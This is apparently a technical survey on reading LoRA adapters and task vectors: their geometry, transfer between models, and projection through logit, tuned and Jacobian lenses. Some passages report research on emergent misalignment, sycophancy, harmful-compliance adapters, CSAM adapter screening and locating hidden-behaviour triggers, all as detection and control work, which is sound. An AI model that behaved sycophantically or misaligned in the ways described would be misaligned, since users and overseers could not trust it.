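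Dataset size is another possible explanation. The query adapters were trained on at most 256 examples, while the adapters in the pool were trained on whole training sets. Those sets have about 1,100 examples for ARC-Challenge and fewer than 1,000 for MBPP, but more than 7,000 each for BoolQ and GSM8K. An encoder that detected the length of training would place every query closer to the two small tasks, whatever its subject. W2T and GLNet both scored higher on the two small tasks than on the two large ones. So did one of the three raw-factor networks, which scored zero on both large tasks, but the other two did not. Size can't explain the whole result, because W2T distinguished science questions from Python and did twice as well as chance on BoolQ. Training every adapter in the pool for the same number of steps would show how much of the result depends on dataset size.

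### Information and distance

When a trained encoder finds the task, the information must be somewhere in the weights. It does not follow that adapters for similar tasks are close together. Suppose each adapter had just two weights, the first depending on the random seed and the second on the subject:

| Adapter | Weights |
|---|---|
| Law 1 | (50, 1) |
| Law 2 | (−40, 1) |
| Medicine 1 | (48, −1) |
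| Medicine 2 | (−42, −1) |

A classifier can sort these adapters perfectly by the sign of the second weight. But each law adapter's nearest neighbour by cosine similarity is a medical one, and Law 1 and Medicine 1 have a cosine above 0.999. The classifier learns in training to ignore the first weight, while the cosine calculation still includes it.

W2T's embedding distances don't avoid this problem, because training shaped the embedding space. The raw cosine is a fairer test of whether distances follow meaning, and its average score of 35.7 is only modestly above chance. If the baseline compared raw factors, though, the ambiguity would have lowered that score.

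In *Adapters as Data*, Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues (2026) trained an autoencoder, without labels, on about 5,700 rank-1 adapters for an image generator. Each adapter had been trained to reproduce one synthetic face. The encoder compressed an adapter's 99,648 weights into a latent code of 79,872 numbers, and the decoder reconstructed an adapter from that code.

The researchers then used labels to look for attributes in the latent space. For each attribute, they fitted the direction along which the codes best predicted the label, and checked how well it ranked adapters outside the training set. The "Male" and "Eyeglasses" directions ranked them best, followed by "Gray Hair", while "Oval Face" did much worse. Moving an adapter's code along a direction changed the generated face accordingly. Along the "Bald" direction, the hairline receded and then disappeared while the rest of the face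 stayed much the same. The "Male" direction changed hair length, jawline and facial hair together, so one direction can combine several attributes that tend to occur together.

These edits are better evidence than classification scores, because a direction that merely tracked a training setting would be unlikely to make someone bald. All the adapters also came from the same training procedure. The ranking scores are less trustworthy, because the full collection has 64,974 adapters but only 9,256 distinct faces, and the researchers split it by adapter rather than by face. Each face has seven adapters on average, and there is roughly a 43 per cent chance that the training set contains another adapter for the same face as a given test adapter. Some of the apparent ability to recognise an attribute may therefore come from recognising the person.

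The attributes could also be found without the autoencoder. The same fit on the raw weights produced a similar transition to baldness, so the order was already in the weights and the encoder preserved it. The latent space added tolerance of noise. Random changes to the weights made the adapters generate meaningless texture, but changes of the same relative size to the latent codes still gave recognisable faces.

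The direction with the most variation accounted for only 3.1 per cent of the total variation in the latent codes, and the top 256 directions together accounted for 40.9 per cent. When variation is spread this widely, a direction for one attribute contributes little to the distance between two adapters. The experiment shows that certain directions have meaning, but not that nearby adapters produce similar faces.

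Some older evidence suggests that raw distances can be useful. *Towards Modular LLMs by Building and Reusing a Library of LoRAs* (2024) compared the flattened LoRA weights of many language tasks. For two base models, the higher the cosine between two tasks' weights, the more difference it made to train on both tasks together. The experiment with dialogue games in the previous section found almost no such link, though with far fewer pairs. Flattened factors may be comparable if every adapter starts from the same random A, since training is then less likely to flip or rescale one adapter's factors relative to another's.

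### Ruling out the recipe

The most careful controls for training settings come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for screening adapters for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without generating any images. The researchers developed it entirely on harmless adapters. Their main benchmark has 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5, in seven categories: faces, animal and plant genera, birds, scenes, objects, textures and land cover. The rank, learning rate and optimiser (the rule for updating the weights) varied at random.

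From each of 16 weight matrices, they took only the strongest output direction, u₁. Because u₁ always has length 1, a classifier that uses it can't rely on the length of the update. The researchers also trained classifiers on other features:

| Feature | Predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest output direction | Category | 0.979 |
| Eight largest singular values per matrix | Category | 0.959 |
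| Length of the update per matrix | Category | 0.850 |
| Strongest input direction | Category | 0.822 |
| Strongest output direction | Rank | 0.51 |
| Strongest output direction | Learning rate | 0.55 |
| Strongest output direction | Optimiser | 0.43 |

The output direction predicts the category but almost nothing about the recipe. Length alone also predicts the category well, and because the recipe was random, length must reflect something about the images. A length-only baseline for W2T would therefore be valuable, although seven broad categories are easier to tell apart than 40 facial attributes.

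The output direction probably does better than the input direction because of how LoRA training starts. B begins at zero and A at random values A₀. Suppose the training data call for an update that responds to an input cue c by adding an output w, so that the gradient for the full matrix is wcᵀ. With a step size η, the first step on B then gives

B₁A₀ = −ηw(A₀ᵀA₀c)ᵀ

The output direction is w up to sign, as it should be, but A₀ᵀA₀ has distorted the cue differently depending on the seed. This matches the repeated mathematics runs described earlier, where output directions agreed between seeds but input directions didn't.

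Africa and colleagues also measured the distance between adapters directly, using the cosine between their output directions. An adapter's nearest neighbour belonged to the same category 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 23 per cent expected for random neighbours given the category sizes. Because this test involves no classifier, it is evidence that distances between adapters can reflect their subject, provided one compares output directions.

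However, each category came from a different source dataset, so neighbours may share a photographic style instead of a subject. The researchers tested a classifier for this problem using birds from two sources. When trained on bird adapters from one source and tested on the other, it scored 0.77 or 0.85, depending on which source was used for training. It scored 0.957 when the training data included both. Much of what the classifier learned therefore applies to a new source, but some of it doesn't. There is no corresponding check for the nearest-neighbour result.

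In a smaller experiment, described in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, Paul (2026) trained adapters for the language model Llama-3.2-3B on pairs of answers, rewarding the worse answer. The worse answer was the more harmful one for one group of adapters and the less helpful one for the other. All other settings were the same. The length of the weight update tracked the number of training steps and did not separate the groups. The update's position along the direction in which the updates varied most separated the groups perfectly and did not correlate with the number of steps.

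Paul found this direction without using labels, but it may still be weak evidence that the objective dominates the geometry. The adapters all used the same random seed and 200 training examples, and those within a group differed mainly in how long they had trained. Each group may therefore be close to a single training run sampled at several points, and any two runs on different data might separate just as well. The experiment lacks a control that compares two groups trained on different examples of the same objective.

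Paul's classifier for telling "healthy" adapters from harmful ones could have detected the training method instead, because the healthy adapters learned by imitating good answers and the harmful ones by comparing pairs. Paul also tested it on adapters made by a third method, which inserts a chosen direction into the weights without training. The classifier rated all of them as healthier than every adapter trained on pairs, even though the adapters made by the third method produced incoherent text. This shows that the classifier doesn't transfer between methods, but not how it would rate a working adapter of another kind.

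### Contrastive weight vectors

Instead of training a classifier to ignore irrelevant differences, one can try to subtract them. Fierro and Roger (2025) fine-tune two copies of a model, one to show a trait and the other to show its opposite. To make the training data, they instruct the model to answer simple questions in, say, a sycophantic way, and then in the opposite way. They remove the instruction before training, so the model learns to behave like that without being told to. The contrastive weight vector is

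w = θ₊ − θ₋

where θ₊ are the weights after training on the trait and θ₋ the weights after training on its opposite. The starting weights cancel, so w is also the difference between the two task vectors. If these are (5, 3, 1) and (5, 3, −1), their cosine is 0.94, because both mostly reflect the shared topic and style of the answers. Their difference is (0, 0, 2), which contains only the trait. As in the task analogies, the effects of a shared training recipe cancel too. Incidental differences between the two sets of answers don't cancel. If the sycophantic answers are longer, w will partly be a vector for long answers.

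Adding a multiple of w to a model's weights strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Fierro and Roger compared this with activation steering, which adds a vector to the residual stream while the model runs. Changing the weights worked better on sycophancy questions unlike those used in training, especially at changing the substance of an answer and not just its tone. They also took a model that was refusing fewer harmful requests after training on mathematics and restored its refusals, including of harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems.

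The vector can also change behaviour it wasn't meant to change. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) tested the method on refusal in five categories of harmful request and compared it with the researchers' own method, which changes only selected parts of the model. When they adjusted the vector's strength so that both methods led to about as many refusals of harmful requests, the vector almost always led to significantly more refusals of harmless ones. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but it suggests that a vector for refusing harmful requests may partly be a vector for refusing in general.

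Fierro and Roger also used contrastive vectors to detect a trait. They studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. They computed the cosine similarity between a vector for "evil" behaviour and the task vectors of models trained on such datasets and on control datasets. With a few exceptions, the similarity was higher for the misaligned models, so it could identify them without a prompt that makes them misbehave. This worked better for models trained with LoRA than for fully fine-tuned ones.

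The measure is a cosine, so the length of the update can't explain the result. Similar training data could explain it when the "evil" vector comes from datasets that cause emergent misalignment. The version built from answers to personality questions is more convincing, since it has less in common with the data under test. Even so, Fierro and Roger doubt that a single, possibly unreliable number would be very useful in practice, and they warn that it may detect only the kinds of bad behaviour that people already know how to demonstrate.

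## The same task learned by different models

If a task vector reflects what its task is about, two different models that learn the same task should change in some similar way. Comparing their weights directly can't reveal this similarity, so researchers compare how fine-tuning changes the models' activations or outputs.

### Why the weights don't line up

If one model has 768 entries in its residual stream and another has 1,024, their weight matrices have different shapes, and the cosine between their task vectors is undefined. Even when the shapes match, separately trained networks order their neurons arbitrarily, as the first section explained, so the same change can fall on different entries in the two models and give a cosine of 0. Real models' coordinates can also be rotated relative to each other, so reordering alone wouldn't line them up.

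In *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026) took updates from a CLIP model fine-tuned on eight image tasks and only padded them to fit a wider CLIP model. The wider model's average accuracy fell by 0.26 points, while a random update raised it by 0.24. Fine-tuning the wider model directly raised it by 31.6 points.

Their own method lines up the activations first. They run the same images through both models and find the map T that best carries the narrow model's activations H_A onto the wide model's activations H_B:

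minimise ‖H_A T − H_B‖², where the rows of T are perpendicular and have length 1

With one such map for a layer's inputs and another for its outputs, the update for the wide model is

τ_B = T_outᵀ τ_A T_in

Carrying over the task's update this way raised accuracy by 5.8 points with one batch of images for the alignment and by 7.8 points with two. Carrying over a random update the same way added less than 0.4 points, so the gain comes from the task's update and not from the alignment. Rinaldi and colleagues conclude that an update's effect, rather than the values of its weights, should define the task. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) likewise aims for an analogous functional effect in the target layer when the models have different widths.

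### A descriptor with no coordinates

In *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, Park and Cho (2026) compare models without using their weights. They propose that fine-tuning on a task is the same object in every model. They call this object the platonic task vector, after Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows of things on a cave wall. Each model's task vector would be a shadow of that object.

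Their measurement applies to models like CLIP, whose image and text vectors have length 1, so that a dot product is a cosine. It uses a fixed set of probe images x_i and a prompt p_j for each class name. With f for the image encoder and g for the text encoder, which stays frozen, the descriptor is a matrix with entries

D_ij = f_ft(x_i) · g(p_j) − f_pre(x_i) · g(p_j)

Suppose a model represents a satellite picture as (0.6, 0.8) before fine-tuning and (0.8, 0.6) afterwards. If its vector for "forest" is (1, 0), the similarity rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so the entry for "forest" is 0.2. If its vector for "river" is (0, 1), the similarity falls from 0.8 to 0.6, so that entry is −0.2. Suppose a second model uses vectors with 1,024 dimensions, and its similarity to "forest" rises from 0.30 to 0.45 while its similarity to "river" falls from 0.25 to 0.15. The two models' rows are (0.2, −0.2) and (0.15,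 −0.10), which have a cosine of 0.98. The rows can be compared because each entry refers to an image and a prompt that both models share, rather than to a coordinate inside either model.

### Six models and eight tasks

Park and Cho used models from six families (CLIP, OpenCLIP, MetaCLIP, EVA-CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP2), which differ in architecture, training data and training objective. They trained a rank-4 LoRA adapter for each model on each of the eight datasets in the original CLIP cosine matrix.

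A descriptor normally covers only its own task's images and class names, which gives 300 rows and 10 columns for EuroSAT but 11,910 rows and 397 columns for SUN397. To compare different tasks, the researchers computed all descriptors on one joint probe set spanning the eight tasks. The descriptor for a model fine-tuned on satellite images therefore also includes that model's responses to digits, cars and textures.

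| Comparison | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Same task, different models (mean) | 0.473 |
| Different tasks, same model (mean) | 0.227 |
| EuroSAT and RESISC45 | 0.573 |
| Pairs among MNIST, SVHN and GTSRB | 0.320 to 0.442 |
| Cars and SUN397 | −0.149 |

On average, the descriptors of the same task in two different models have about twice the cosine similarity of the descriptors of different tasks in the same model. This is a demanding comparison because two fine-tunes of one model also share that model's peculiarities. The most similar pairs are the same as in the weight-space matrix. But the two satellite tasks have a cosine of 0.573, which is higher than a single task typically has across models, so the descriptor doesn't always separate a task from a closely related one.

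The choice of probes affects these numbers. With four of the models as targets, the average agreement between models on each task's own probes was 0.59 rather than 0.47. The joint set may also favour some tasks. If it pools the usual thirty images per class, 78 per cent of its images come from Cars and SUN397, which have by far the most classes.

### How much the models share

Park and Cho treat each descriptor as a shared part plus a model-specific remainder. Suppose the remainders are perpendicular to each other and to the shared part, and each is η times as long as the shared part. Two models' descriptors then have a cosine of

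1 / (1 + η²)

A cosine of 0.473 gives η = 1.06, so the remainder is about as large as the shared part. The higher cosine of 0.59 gives η = 0.83.

The remainder must come mostly from differences between the models, because it is too large to be explained by random variation between training runs. When the researchers repeated the EuroSAT and texture fine-tunes with three seeds on three of the models, descriptors from the same model and task had cosines of 0.93 to 0.97.

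The weight updates from those repeated runs had cosines of only 0.14 to 0.24, but nearly perpendicular updates can have the same effect. For example, two updates with the same output direction, (1, 0), but different input directions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), have a cosine of 0. Yet for the input (1, 1), both add (1, 0) to the output. This situation is probably common, because LoRA gives each seed its own random input directions.

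Some of the agreement between models may come from their text encoders, which fine-tuning left unchanged. A change that moves an image towards "forest" tends to move it towards "woodland" as well, and the six models largely agree on which class names are similar (cosine 0.88 to 0.97). Park and Cho removed these overlaps by rewriting the descriptors in terms of perpendicular directions. Agreement between models on the same task then fell from 0.47 to 0.10, below the agreement between different tasks, which fell from 0.23 to 0.15.

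They argue that the relations between class names are part of the meaning the models share, and that removing them destroys the reference needed for the comparison. The rewriting also magnifies faint directions, which noise affects most. Still, the result shows that the agreement depends heavily on how the models already arrange the class names, not only on what fine-tuning adds.

### Moving a task into another model

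To test whether the shared part is useful, Park and Cho took the descriptors of two tasks from two models and edited a third model to reproduce them. The edit multiplies the third model's image vectors by a matrix:

f_new = (I + αA) f_pre

They choose A by least squares, so that the similarities on the probe images change as the descriptor specifies, and set α to 0.5. For two tasks, they add the two matrices. The third model needs the descriptors, probe images and class names, but no labels and none of the other models' weights.

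| Edit | Task A | Task B | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 61.0% | 72.3% |
| Task A's descriptor only | 80.6% | 59.9% | 71.0% |
| Task B's descriptor only | 59.5% | 73.9% | 70.5% |
| Both descriptors | 79.1% | 72.6% | 69.1% |
| Both, from the edited model's own fine-tuning | 83.6% | 76.7% | 71.4% |
| Random descriptor | 32.4% | 32.6% | 23.4% |

The averages cover 3,360 combinations of models and tasks, except in the last two rows, which cover 168. Descriptors from other models achieved 80 per cent of the gain from the edited model's own descriptors on task A, and 74 per cent on task B. Both percentages are relative to the gain from editing a single layer. Applying the full fine-tuned adapters gives about 91 per cent accuracy on the four models for which the paper lists it.

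The random descriptor has the same shape and overall size as a real one, but it badly damaged the model. This shows that not every edit of this size helps, but it is a weak test. The edits with a single descriptor are better evidence. Each raised accuracy on its own task and slightly lowered it on the other, so the descriptors must contain information about particular tasks. By contrast, copying the weight updates unchanged between models of the same architecture left accuracy at its starting value of 56.7 per cent.

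The results vary widely by task. The next table shows the average agreement between models on each task's own probes and the share of the gain lost when the descriptor comes from another model.

| Task | Agreement | Gain lost |
|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 0.79 | 11% |
| MNIST | 0.51 | 13% |
| GTSRB | 0.89 | 14% |
| RESISC45 | 0.87 | 24% |
| SVHN | 0.41 | 25% |
| DTD (textures) | 0.41 | 33% |
| Cars | 0.81 | 61% |
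| SUN397 | 0.06 | 85% |

Agreement between models' descriptors predicts transfer poorly. EuroSAT and Cars have almost the same agreement, but Cars loses a far larger share of its gain in transfer. The percentages for Cars and SUN397 are unreliable, since even the model's own descriptors add only about two points on those datasets. Regardless of those percentages, SUN397 is a problem for the theory because its descriptors are nearly perpendicular across models that learn it.

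For most of these tasks, the models share a component that transfers between them, but it makes up only about half of the descriptor's squared length, and for scene recognition it almost vanishes. The claim that all models share one task vector is therefore too strong. All six models were trained by matching images with text, which may have made them unusually alike. In a smaller test with four models of sound and text, descriptors from other models kept about 61 per cent of the available gain on everyday sounds but only 20 per cent on music genres.

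Park and Cho also tested task analogies, and their result weakens the earlier evidence for them. On photographs and sketches, the full analogy beat the unedited model, as Ilharco and colleagues had found. But its best version beat the better of its two added vectors, used alone, by only 0.1 points, which is within the noise. This was true even for ordinary weight-space task vectors within one model. Leaving out the subtraction usually helped slightly. Fine-tuning on the target task itself added only about two points, so there was little room for the analogy to help. Still, the result suggests that a single related task vector may account for most of an analogy's gain.

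### Fine-tuned language models

Xu, Sethi and colleagues (2025), in *Delta Activations*, compare language models by how fine-tuning changes their activations. They feed the same prompt x to the fine-tuned model and its base model, and take the last layer's activation h at the last token. The model's embedding is the average difference over N prompts:

v = (1/N) Σ (h_ft(x_i) − h_base(x_i))

The main experiments use five prompts that ask for a response to a task without specifying the task. Xu and colleagues chose such prompts after noticing that fine-tuned models sometimes answer them with material from the subject they were fine-tuned on. For example, a model trained on code began writing a function to check whether a number is prime.

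The experiment used three base models, each with 15 LoRA adapters, three for each of five domains (law, mathematics, medicine, common sense and programming). The three adapters for a domain were trained on separate sets of 3,000 examples from the same dataset.

The researchers measured clustering by the silhouette score. If a is a model's average distance to the others in its domain, and b its average distance to the nearest other domain, the score is

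s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

With a = 2 and b = 5, the score is 0.6. A score of 1 means tight, well-separated clusters, and a negative score means the model is closer to another domain than to its own.

| Representation | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattened adapter weights | −0.035 | −0.060 | −0.034 | −0.043 |
| Positions of the largest 1% of weight changes | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.229 | 0.190 |
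| Embeddings of the models' written answers | 0.221 | −0.053 | 0.096 | 0.087 |
| Activation differences | 0.645 | 0.545 | 0.653 | 0.614 |

A fine-tune's effect can therefore have clear structure even when its raw weights seem to have almost none. The weights still contain the information, since the activation differences come from them, and even the positions of the largest weight changes give a positive score. Flattening an adapter's factors also adds the ambiguity and random input directions described in the previous section. Africa and colleagues found clear neighbourhoods when they compared output directions alone.

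The silhouette score is also close to zero when structure is consistent but weak. Suppose the cosine is always 0.05 between adapters from the same domain and 0.02 between adapters from different domains. Every adapter's nearest neighbour would then come from its own domain, yet the score would be only about 0.02 or 0.03, depending on the measure of distance. So a low score for flattened weights is weak evidence that the tasks left no trace in them.

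The training setup explains little of the clustering by activations. When Xu and colleagues varied the number of training examples within each domain from 100 to 10,000, the score stayed at 0.62, but it fell to 0.38 when they varied the learning rate fortyfold. With full fine-tuning instead of LoRA, the score for Llama was 0.63.

It is less clear whether the clusters reflect subject or format, because each domain has a single dataset, so legal models share a style of question and answer as well as a subject. A further test on five parts of a general instruction dataset, which differ in both format and content, gave 0.41. Separating the two explanations would require several datasets on one subject in different formats, and datasets on different subjects in one format.

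The score also depends on the prompts. It fell from 0.61 to 0.42 with prompts from particular domains, perhaps because they push every model towards the same subject. Any comparison of effects has this limitation, because a change that none of the prompts bring out will not appear in the embedding.

The method works only partly across different base models. For adapters trained on Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, the activation differences grouped by domain across the two models, with a score of 0.39. These models are closely related and have activations of the same size. Llama-3.2-1B has shorter activation vectors, so Xu and colleagues used another measure to compare it with Llama-3.1-8B. They sampled 20 continuations of each prompt and recorded how fine-tuning changed each continuation's average predictability per token. As with the image descriptors, each number refers to an item both models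 can process, in this case a piece of text. This measure recovered four of the five domains with a score of 0.32, though from only ten fine-tuned models.

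## How a vector is projected onto vocabulary tokens

Activation differences can group fine-tuned models by subject, but the researchers name the groups, already knowing what each model learned. To read a task vector itself as words, researchers must first derive a residual-stream vector from it, because the unembedding matrix only applies to residual-stream vectors.

### From weights to the residual stream

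*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) divides a transformer's matrices into writers, which add to the residual stream, and readers, which take it as input. The two writers in each layer are the last matrix of the attention module and the last matrix of the multilayer perceptron.

For a writer, the output directions u of the weight update ΔW are residual-stream vectors, so one can project them directly. On an input x, the update adds

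ΔW x = σ₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

How much each direction contributes on a given input depends on the input x as well as the singular values σ. Suppose σ₁ is 3 and σ₂ is 1, but x has a dot product of 0.1 with v₁ and 2 with v₂. The update then adds 0.3u₁ + 2u₂, which is mostly u₂ even though σ₂ is smaller. Projecting ΔWx onto the vocabulary accounts for this. It also fixes the sign, which the singular value decomposition leaves open, but it requires choosing an x.

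The activation difference is also a residual-stream vector. At the output of a single matrix, it is

W_ft x_ft − W_pre x_pre = ΔW x_ft + W_pre(x_ft − x_pre)

where x_ft and x_pre are the inputs that reach the matrix in the two models. The second term contains the effects of weight changes in earlier layers. An activation difference therefore combines everything that fine-tuning changed up to that point, while ΔWx isolates one matrix.

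Each of these vectors can miss a change made by fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changes only the readers, the writers' ΔW is zero and has no directions to project. Reordering a layer's hidden neurons doesn't affect behaviour, but it makes ΔW large in every direction, which can hide the real change. Neither problem affects the activation difference, but that difference depends on the chosen text.

For a weight matrix that reads from the residual stream, the input directions v are the ones in that stream. They describe what the layer has learned to respond to rather than what it adds. Petrowitsch and colleagues use them to look for the phrase that triggers a hidden behaviour.

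### The logit lens

The simplest vocabulary projection treats a vector from any layer as if it had come from the last one:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. The function norm is the model's final normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard length. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020.

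Take a toy model with three entries in its residual stream and four tokens in its vocabulary. To project the direction u = (1, 0, 0), one takes its dot product with each row of W_U:

| Token | Row of W_U | Score of u | Score of −u |
|---|---|---|---|
| whale | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | −2 |
| sea | (1, 2, 0) | 1 | −1 |
| court | (−1, 0, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| the | (0, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

If norm rescales u to length √3, it multiplies every score by 1.73, and softmax then gives "whale" 82 per cent and "sea" 15 per cent. Reversing the sign of u reverses the ranking and puts "court" first, so Petrowitsch and colleagues project both u and −u. They use the base model's unembedding matrix, W_U, for every vector so that changes to the matrix can't affect the comparison.

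### Why a weight change might contain words

*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) explains why training should leave readable directions in the weights. Earlier researchers, including Dar and colleagues (2022), had projected the weights of trained models onto tokens. Katz and colleagues did the same with gradients, which determine how one training step changes the weights.

When a model trains on a prompt of n tokens, the gradient for each matrix is a sum of at most n simple pieces. Each piece combines the input that the matrix received at one position with an error signal sent back from the output. At the last layer, the error signal is

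Σ_k (p_k − y_k) w_k

where p_k is the probability the model gave to token k, w_k is that token's row of W_U, and y_k is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Suppose the toy model gives "whale" 0.1, "sea" 0.2, "court" 0.3 and "the" 0.4, and the correct answer is "whale". The error signal is −0.9w_whale + 0.2w_sea + 0.3w_court + 0.4w_the, which comes to (−1.9, −0.9, 0.2). Training moves the weights the opposite way, so the writer's update has the output direction (1.9, 0.9, −0.2). This direction scores 4.7 for "whale", 3.7 for "sea", −0.7 for "the" and −2.3 for "court", so the logit lens recovers the word the model was learning.

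Katz and colleagues call this process "imprint and shift". In the first matrix of a multilayer perceptron, training adds or subtracts copies of that matrix's inputs, and in the second it shifts the output towards the new target. In one example, they edit a model to answer "Paris" after "Lionel Messi plays for". The first matrix's gradient projects to "team", and the second matrix's gradient moves the output towards "Paris". The error signal also reaches earlier layers through the residual stream, partly unchanged, which helps to explain why the logit lens can work on those layers.

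A task vector is harder to read than a single gradient because it sums thousands of steps with different target words, and because common optimisers rescale each weight's change separately. In the formula, a correct token has a coefficient of only −0.01 if the model already gave it a probability of 0.99, but −0.9 if the model gave it 0.1. The update therefore favours words that the base model didn't expect, which may relate to the format or tone of the training answers rather than their subject.

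### Middle layers

The logit lens relies on the assumption that a direction means the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one, which may be false. For example, if the later layers of the toy model swap the first and third entries of every vector, a middle-layer vector (0, 0, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0) by the last layer and favours "whale". Applying the logit lens to the middle-layer vector would instead rank "court" first.

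This kind of failure happens in practice. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite findings by Belrose and colleagues that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens, which puts a trained map with a matrix A and a constant vector b in front of the unembedding matrix:

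tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

Each layer has its own A and b, trained so that the result matches the model's final prediction. This assumes that whatever predicts the output also describes the activation.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) shows where that assumption fails. On one prompt, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to work out "Mars" before it could answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38 per cent of the way through the model and mostly skipped "Mars". In roughly the first third of the layers, removing the constant b left readouts almost identical to the logit lens's, so the tuned lens was predicting from b and hardly using the activation.

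This matters for task vectors because b cancels when one subtracts two activations:

(Ah_ft + b) − (Ah_pre + b) = A(h_ft − h_pre)

Only A is left to translate an activation difference, and in those early layers A barely changes it, so the tuned lens should give much the same token list as the logit lens.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues propose measuring a direction's effect instead of training a map to predict the output. If one nudges an activation slightly, the model's final activations shift too. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives this shift for every possible small nudge. The researchers average it over 1,000 prompts, over the positions t of the nudge, and over the same and later positions t′ where its effect appears:

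J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

In the toy model, J_ℓ is the matrix that swaps a vector's first and third entries. It turns (0, 0, 1) into (1, 0, 0), so "whale" correctly ranks first. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged.

The Jacobian lens also suits weight changes because back-propagation carries the error signal from the last layer to layer ℓ by multiplying it by the transpose of the Jacobian for that prompt. Training towards "whale" should therefore change a middle-layer writer roughly along J_ℓᵀw_whale, which is (0, 1, 2) in the toy model. The logit lens scores this vector 4 for "court" and 1 for "whale". The Jacobian lens first maps it to (2, 1, 0), which scores 5 for "whale" and −2 for "court".

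Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts on which the model had to compute a known intermediate word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these words higher than the other lenses did on all six sets, with a modest advantage over the logit lens on two and a substantial one on four. On the Mars prompt, it showed "color", "Mars" and "red" in turn, while the logit lens gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58 per cent of the model. On prompts that needed several steps, removing the Jacobian-lens direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction, so the Jacobian-lens directions had more to do with the computation.

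All these tests used activations from a running model. A direction from a weight update is a different kind of input, but the arithmetic is the same. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) applies the lens to directions in two ways. It lists the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens, and it finds a small set of token vectors (rows of W_U J_ℓ) whose weighted sum approximates the direction. The second method avoids filling the list with near-duplicates.

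Even a good token list may cover only a small part of a vector. Gurnee and colleagues extracted vectors for individual concepts and approximated each with 16 token vectors, which accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance. This readable part largely determined the model's answer when it had to think of, say, a sport and name it. Exchanging one concept for another along the readable part put the new word among the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an exchange of equal size along the remainder. The model may still need the remainder for behaviour that doesn't involve naming the concept.

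### What the average leaves out

An average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian of any particular prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1,

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

Here, a is the average size of the direction's effect, ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later token positions, and ρ_c measures how consistent it is across contexts. Both ρ_τ and ρ_c range from 0 to 1.

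If a direction raises the score of "yes" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, its effect has an average size of 3, but ρ_c is 0, so the lens shows nothing. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of the rule "today is opposite day", which changes how the model must process everything after it. Fine-tuning can teach a model to respond in opposite ways to different prompts, and the directions responsible could have strong effects that the lens doesn't show.

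The average also leaves out rare contexts by design, because Gurnee and colleagues wanted to measure the model's general tendency to say a word rather than how it uses a concept in one sentence. This helps in reading a task vector if the task has a named subject, but helps less if the task is a procedure.

| Lens | Map before unembedding | Assumption | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | None | Middle layers use the same directions as the last | Fragments in early layers |
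| Tuned | Trained, Ah + b | What predicts the output describes the activation | Skips to the final answer |
| Jacobian | Averaged Jacobian, J_ℓ h | The average small effect is representative | Misses effects that vary by context |

All three lenses score single tokens, so a concept that takes several tokens can appear only in pieces. The Jacobian lens's output is also mostly noise in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, and in the last few layers all three lenses just show the next token. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists the reliance on single tokens and the shift towards the output in the last layers among the method's main limitations.

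### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier trained on activations labeled by whether they have some property. It computes w · h + b, where h is the activation, w is a weight vector of the same length, and b is a constant. If the probe is accurate on new examples, the activations contain information about the property. Since w has the same shape as a residual-stream vector, it can be projected onto vocabulary tokens, but the probe's training gives no reason to expect those tokens to name the property.

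In the toy model, let s be 1 when a text is about whales and −1 when it isn't, and let n be random noise. Suppose the activations are

h = (s + 3n, n, 0)

The weights w = (1, −3, 0) cancel the noise, because s + 3n − 3n = s, so the probe classifies every text correctly. But the average difference between texts about whales and other texts points along (1, 0, 0), which the logit lens reads as "whale". Under the same lens, the probe's weights rank "the" first with a score of 3, followed by "whale" and "court" at −1 and "sea" at −5.

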